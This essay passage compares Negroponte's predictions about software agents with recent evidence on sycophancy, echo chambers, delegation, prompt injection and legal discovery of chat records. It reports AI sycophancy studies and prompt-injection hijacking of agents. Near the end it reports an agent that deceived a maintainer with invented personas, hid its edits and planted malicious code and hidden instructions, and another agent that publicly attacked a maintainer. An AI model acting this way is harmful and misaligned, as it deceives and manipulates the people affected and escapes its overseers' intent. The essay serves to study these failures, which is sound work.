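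One imaginary user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and is at a market with just enough credit for the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee when it was given prepared replies, but when it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. Negroponte's 1970 point about rules and context applies here, because the model had the user's preference right but followed it in the wrong situation.

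These figures probably somewhat understate the models' performance, because Lu and colleagues left out replies that covered both possibilities, which many users would find helpful. One language model wrote the situations and another judged the replies. Still, the models were given the relevant preference every time and did not have to infer it.

Negroponte's prediction that agents would model their users and learn over time has partly come true. Millions of people use software that remembers what they have told it, but it is much worse at inferring what they have not said and at determining when not to apply a preference.

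### The bootlicker

Negroponte saw in 1969 that if the reward selector repeats whatever pleases the architect, an architect with poor judgement will get more and more bad buildings. In the parking example, a selector that responds only to the architect's pleasure will keep a good-looking ramp even if it scrapes the bottom of every car. Negroponte wrote that the selector must not make the machine "the minion or bootlicker of bad design", and that it should probably take account of goals as well as results.

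Researchers now call this sycophancy, and people do reward it with their approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts an analysis of comparisons of answers Anthropic collected for training. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, and they sometimes chose a persuasive, flattering answer over a correct one.

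In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after a few days because the new version praised almost anything. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. This was almost exactly the fault Negroponte had described.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests for sycophancy in three ways. In one, a user disputes a correct answer and the researchers record whether the model gives it up. Fanous and colleagues, who devised that test in *SycEval* (2025), found that three leading models of the time switched from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15 per cent of cases. In another, users describe their background and beliefs before asking which side of an argument the model supports.

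The third study, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), measures how often models protect the user's self-image when giving personal advice. Eleven models did this 45 percentage points more often than people did. When the models were shown each side of a moral dispute separately, they told both parties they were in the right in 48 per cent of cases. All these figures come from models that have since been replaced.

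Training on approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* notes that one group found sycophancy in models that had learned only from text, but that a later attempt to find it in OpenAI's models of that kind failed. People flatter each other in writing, so a model could learn to flatter to some extent before anyone rewards it for doing so.

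Memory can make the problem worse, because an assistant that knows a person's opinions has more opinions to agree with. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and colleagues tested this with two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Models tended to agree more when they had the user's history, and a stored profile of the user had the largest effect. Negroponte's wish for a machine that knows its user therefore conflicts with his wish for one that is no bootlicker.

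### Sunstein and the Daily Me

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote *Republic.com* (2001) as a critique of the Daily Me. He argued that citizens of a democracy need to come across subjects and opinions they would not have chosen, and to have some experiences in common. In his view, a newspaper edited for one reader would provide neither. People would hear mostly from those who agreed with them and become more extreme.

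Negroponte had considered chance discoveries. In the 1994 column in Elon University's collection, he said readers wanted different things on a Monday morning and a Sunday afternoon, and that serendipity mattered little on the Monday. *Being Digital* calls the leisurely Sunday paper The Daily Us. But he treated variety as something readers would request when they were in the mood, whereas Sunstein worried about people who never requested it.

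Negroponte's prediction of the Daily Me has partly come true. Personalised feeds are common and assistants can write a news summary for one reader, but most people still get their news as a stream of separate items. No agent reads everything, partly because many publishers charge for access or block automated readers.

The best evidence on Sunstein's objection comes from social networks. Nyhan and colleagues, working with Meta, found that the median American Facebook user in 2020 got about half of what they saw from like-minded sources and only about 15 per cent from sources on the other political side. That fits Sunstein's argument about what people see. The researchers then cut like-minded content by about a third for some of 23,000 users during the three months around the presidential election. Those users' political attitudes did not measurably change, which counts against his argument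 about how such content affects people's views.

A more recent experiment did find an effect. In 2024 Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts that expressed hostility to political opponents up or down the feeds of about 1,250 X users. After ten days, users who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The effect is small, and it came from hostile posts, while Sunstein was mainly concerned about a lack of variety.

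Assistants could also narrow what people see through the questions users choose to ask. Sharma, Liao and Xiao, in *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), found that people who searched by talking with a language model asked more one-sided questions than people using ordinary web search. The bias grew when the model shared their opinion.

So far the evidence supports Sunstein's claims about what people see more than his claims about how it affects them. None of these experiments tests his point about common experience, because each changed the information that some people received and left it unchanged for the rest of the country.

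## Agents that act for people, and whether they can be trusted

In 1994 Negroponte told a conference organised by Hewlett-Packard that the future of computing would be "100 per cent driven by delegating to, rather than manipulating computers", according to New Scientist's *Software's special agents* (1994). Instead of pointing, dragging and clicking, people would tell the computer what result they wanted and leave the steps to software.

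He applied the idea to the web in "Double Agents", his *Wired* column for March 1995, which is excerpted in Elon University's Elon/Pew Predictions Database. He wrote that the people who surfed the web were mainly those who had the time. He predicted that agents would browse for people, so that almost as few would browse the web themselves as used libraries at the time. The comparison was odd, because a 1996 US government survey found that about two-thirds of households had used a public library in the past year.

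*Being Digital* went further. It predicted that people would send out agents to collect information, as a sheriff sends out a posse, and that "Agents will dispatch agents", according to another entry in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database. In 2000 Negroponte predicted that machines would be the web's heaviest users within three years.

### How much people delegate

Negroponte's forecast that people would delegate tasks to machines has partly come true. Chatterji and colleagues (2025) found that about 40 per cent of ChatGPT messages asked it to produce something, such as a letter or a piece of code, while about half asked for information or advice. Handing over whole jobs is less common. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 23 per cent of organisations were expanding their use of AI agents, which are language models that take a series of actions with software tools, and another 39 per cent were experimenting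 with them. People still do most things on a phone or a spreadsheet by hand, so Negroponte's forecast that agent-based interfaces would become the dominant kind has also come only partly true.

Negroponte's forecast about browsing has come partly true. Billions of people still browse, but software now reads web pages for a great many people, and some of them don't go on to visit the pages themselves. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that Google users clicked on a search result in 8 per cent of visits when the results page included an AI summary, and in 15 per cent when it did not.

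Negroponte's forecast that agents would dispatch other agents has come true. In the research tools that AI companies sell, one agent divides up a question, sends several others to search at the same time, and combines what they find. Negroponte expected these helpers to be specialists. In a passage kept by Elon University, he thought a "centralized omniscient Orwellian character" less likely than many programs and appliances that were each good at one thing. Instead, the helpers are usually copies of one general model running on one company's servers.

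Machines became the web's heaviest users, though later than he said. The security company Incapsula reported in 2012 that automated programs made 51 per cent of visits to its customers' sites. The share later fell and rose again, and Imperva, which had bought Incapsula, put it at 51 per cent for 2024. No comparable count exists for 2003, but the prediction is best graded as met late. Few of these programs serve a person as a butler would. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found that AI bots made about 4 per cent of requests for web pages in 2025. Search engines, price checkers and attack programs made many of the others.

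Negroponte also expected robots to do physical chores. In *Digital Fables and Foibles*, he imagined a household robot with legs for the stairs, arms for dusting, hands for carrying drinks and a ferocious bark to deter burglars. He guessed that 100,000 people would pay $100,000 each for one, and wrote that this $10 billion market would not "go overlooked for long". The forecast has not come true. Thirty years later, the usual household robot is a vacuum cleaner on wheels. The company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid in October 2025, and planned to have human operators guide it by remote control through chores it had not learned.

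### Booking a trip

Ellen Germain, the journalist who reported Negroponte's 1994 talk, gave the most detailed description of an agent booking a holiday. In her example, a traveller's holiday is less than a week away and she has booked nothing. Her agent already has a record of her preference for walking over lying in the sun, and of where she likes to sit on each type of aircraft. It searches the travel agencies' computers, then sends her videos of a few hotels.

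In Negroponte's own writing, the helper would also send out further agents to search, reset the alarm clock if the flight was late, and protect the traveller's privacy. In a part of "Double Agents" kept in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he wrote that marketers look at what people have bought and try to guess why. An owner could instead tell an agent what they wanted, and the agent could "anonymously let the digital marketplace know". Sellers would then respond. According to Elon University, he had suggested in 1994 that a trusted company, perhaps a telephone company, could pass on advertising while keeping customers' identities secret.

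In late 2026, a traveller types a request to an AI assistant, such as a week's walking in Madeira for under £900. The assistant adds what it has stored about her, and can first go wrong here by applying a preference that doesn't suit this trip. It then writes a plan and opens a browser. It reads the page or a screenshot of it, chooses one action, such as clicking a date, and checks what has changed before choosing the next. It may do this dozens of times. Once it has found a flight and a hotel, it normally asks her to approve the payment before continuing. If she has given it access to her email, it can watch for delays on the day of travel.

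Agents have become much better at carrying out tasks on a computer. Xue and colleagues (2025) gave several agents 300 tasks on live websites, and the best, OpenAI's Operator, completed 61 per cent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 completed about 93 per cent of the same tasks. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary desktop tasks, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 38 per cent in January 2025 to 75 per cent in March 2026, slightly above the 72 per cent that people scored.

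A trip, however, involves several tasks. Suppose an agent books the flight, hotel, airport transfer and insurance correctly 93 per cent of the time each, and that a mistake in one does not affect the others. It then gets all four right on about 75 per cent of trips (0.93⁴), so about one trip in four has a mistake. The traveller therefore still has to check the dates before she pays, which uses up some of the time she saved.

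Some sites also turn agents away. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's agent shopped in customers' accounts while posing as an ordinary browser. Amazon wanted such agents to identify themselves, whereas Negroponte had imagined buyers staying anonymous. His forecast has not come true. A seller may not know who is asking while an assistant searches, but no market exists in which buyers ordinarily post anonymous requests and wait for sellers to answer them, and an airline needs the passenger's name in any case.

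### Lanier on whose side the agent is on

The agent may also pick the wrong hotel because the hotel has learned how the agent chooses. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, predicted this in 1996 in *My Problem with Agents*: "Today's advertising agencies will become tomorrow's counter-agent agencies." He wrote that these agencies would find out how agents made their choices and attract them "like flowers wooing bees", while ordinary people without that information would become invisible.

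Businesses now pay consultants to get their products mentioned by AI assistants. Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) found that additions such as quotations and statistics could raise a web page's visibility in AI-written answers by up to 40 per cent. Allouah and colleagues (2025) tested shopping agents in a simulated online shop. A product's position on the page affected whether the agents bought it, and small changes to its description could greatly increase the seller's sales. Lanier was right that businesses would try to influence agents. His broader fear that agents would do to the web what commercials did to television is harder to judge. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, but it labels them and says they do not influence the answers.

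Lanier's other objection was that an agent might seem clever only because its owner had become simpler. He argued that people are more flexible than computers and would gradually fit their lives to the categories in the agent's database, as many already did to get a good credit rating. Language models have weakened part of this argument, because people can describe unusual tastes in their own words instead of choosing from a list. But people do change how they present themselves to software. In twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants, Goergen and colleagues (2025) found that people who thought an AI was assessing them emphasized their analytical side over intuition and emotion. Those people wanted to pass an assessment, such as one for a job. It is still unknown whether anyone's tastes become simpler after years with a personal assistant.

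### Brown and Duguid on judgement

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist at Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid admired agents but thought their promoters misunderstood what people do when they delegate. They argued in *The Social Life of Information* that orders can never cover every case. Trade unions, for example, can bring a workplace to a halt by having everyone follow their contracts to the letter. A good assistant sometimes disobeys because circumstances have changed. A human broker might hold back a share order when there are too few buyers, while an online system carries it out and loses the customer's money.

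Brown and Duguid concluded that judgement and discretion "are not features of software", because people acquire them by living among other people. That was true of the agents of their day, which followed rules of the form "when x happens, do y", but it is no longer entirely true. An AI assistant asked for a quiet hotel will usually avoid one above a nightclub, though nobody has given it a rule about nightclubs. It learned such things from text, a possibility Brown and Duguid did not consider.

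Their argument about bargaining has held up better. People who haggle also look after the relationship, and will drop a demand they are entitled to make if pressing it would do damage. In experiments at IBM and MIT, software that pursued only the price had already started price wars and driven human suppliers out of the market. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built a simulated market in which language models bought and sold for people. The buyers' agents tended to take the first offer they received, so answering quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

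Brown and Duguid also asked who would answer for an agent's mistakes. They feared that agents would have "autonomy without accountability" and that owners would be accountable for software they could not control. A Canadian tribunal faced this question in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay.

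### Informers, hijackers and witnesses

In a 1994 column in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, Negroponte wrote that people were comfortable with an all-knowing agent in a television set or a pocket, but were right to be uneasy about one in the network. He noted that butlers and maids had often testified against former employers, and that the most trusted agents "know the most about us".

In "Double Agents", excerpted in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, Negroponte wrote that a video shop, a credit card company and a telephone company could pool their records "in a few keystrokes". If every supermarket bill and postal delivery were added, a person would become an approximation of their own computer model.

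Maes, whose mail agent learned by watching its user, was more hopeful. When John Brockman, publisher of the website Edge, suggested that companies would run the agents and sell what they learned, she said the information would belong to the user. Her company Firefly and the browser maker Netscape had proposed a standard that would require sites to request each piece of personal information and let users refuse. When Brockman asked if that was naive, she said it was not. The proposal contributed to a later web standard, but most browsers never fully supported it. Trading in personal data became a large business, so Negroponte's warning about pooled records came true.

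In the same column, according to the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, Negroponte divided agents into two kinds. One would stay at home, on a wrist or in a radio, and read what came in. The other would carry messages across the net and would need protection from kidnapping, or "agent-napping". He thought the stay-at-home kind could be "hermetically sealed" to some degree.

This warning has also come true, as hijacking is now a serious problem. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or email for an agent to read, so they rarely need to seize the agent itself. A language model receives its owner's request and the attacker's text in the same form, and may follow the attacker's. An agent booking a hotel could be made to forward its owner's email. An agent can be attacked this way even if it never moves to another computer. When Anthropic tested its browser agent in August 2025, such attacks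 worked 23.6 per cent of the time without special defences and 11.2 per cent with them. Later models resist these attacks far better, but OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

Negroponte's third warning, in the same passage of the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, was that courts would one day "agonize" over whether agents could give evidence against their owners. He expected readers to laugh at it. In The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in 2025 to keep chats that users had deleted, and later to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his defence lacked the protection given to conversations with a lawyer. The warning has partly come true. Courts treat an assistant's records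 as documents and have not had to decide whether the assistant can be a witness, but the difference is small for the person whose words are read out in court.

### Can a machine turn on people without a will?

These warnings all concern agents that serve the wrong person, but an agent might also do harm even if nobody has corrupted it. In *Being Nicholas*, a 1995 *Wired* interview, Bass told Negroponte that his talk of butlers and chauffeurs was "classist" and asked what would happen if computers became the masters. Negroponte replied that people constantly delegate to others who know more than they do, and that when he flew, he hoped the pilot knew more about aeroplanes than he did.

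Negroponte doubted that robots that had once carried the groceries would start "hurling paving stones at us", or that supercomputers would keep people as pets. He thought the issue had more to do with "consciousness and volition than being smart". He expected machines to be smarter than people, but he did not believe in artificial consciousness. His reasoning seems to be that a machine would need a will of its own to turn on people, that only something conscious can have a will, and that machines will never be conscious.

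A test in July 2026 bears on the first two steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was measuring how well agents could find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It gave them access to the real internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions.

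In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also tried to hijack other people's AI tools by planting hidden instructions for them. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI had not forbidden deception because it had not thought such an instruction clearly necessary. A human contractor would not have needed one, which illustrates Brown and Duguid's point about unwritten rules.

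Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI then tested whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, they restarted the task just before the attack, using software that imitated the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Once they had added about four, the model more often than not said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

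The model's reasons were often bad. For example, the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, and the model took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. A person who used such a tool would have the same file. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people.

The researchers explain the behavior without appealing to consciousness. They point to a difficult task, poor reasoning and training that may not have carried over from answering questions to doing long jobs. Negroponte's reassurance fails whether or not Mythos 5 is conscious. If it is not, he was wrong to think a machine must be conscious to pursue a goal harmfully, and if it is, he was wrong about artificial consciousness.

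His view still has much in its favor. He was talking about rebellion, whereas Mythos 5 was trying to do what AISI had asked. It did not attack AISI's own systems or try to break out of them. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The programmer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing filters. Greater ability also did not always make matters worse. The newer Opus 5.5 made no attacks in the replayed scenario, though Järviniemi and colleagues thought this might be partly because it more often suspected it was being tested.

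The closest case so far to a machine turning on a person happened outside any test. According to Anthropic (2026), a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts, rejected an AI agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Negroponte had good reason to say that intelligence alone gives a machine no motive to turn on anyone, but this agent needed no motive beyond getting its code accepted.
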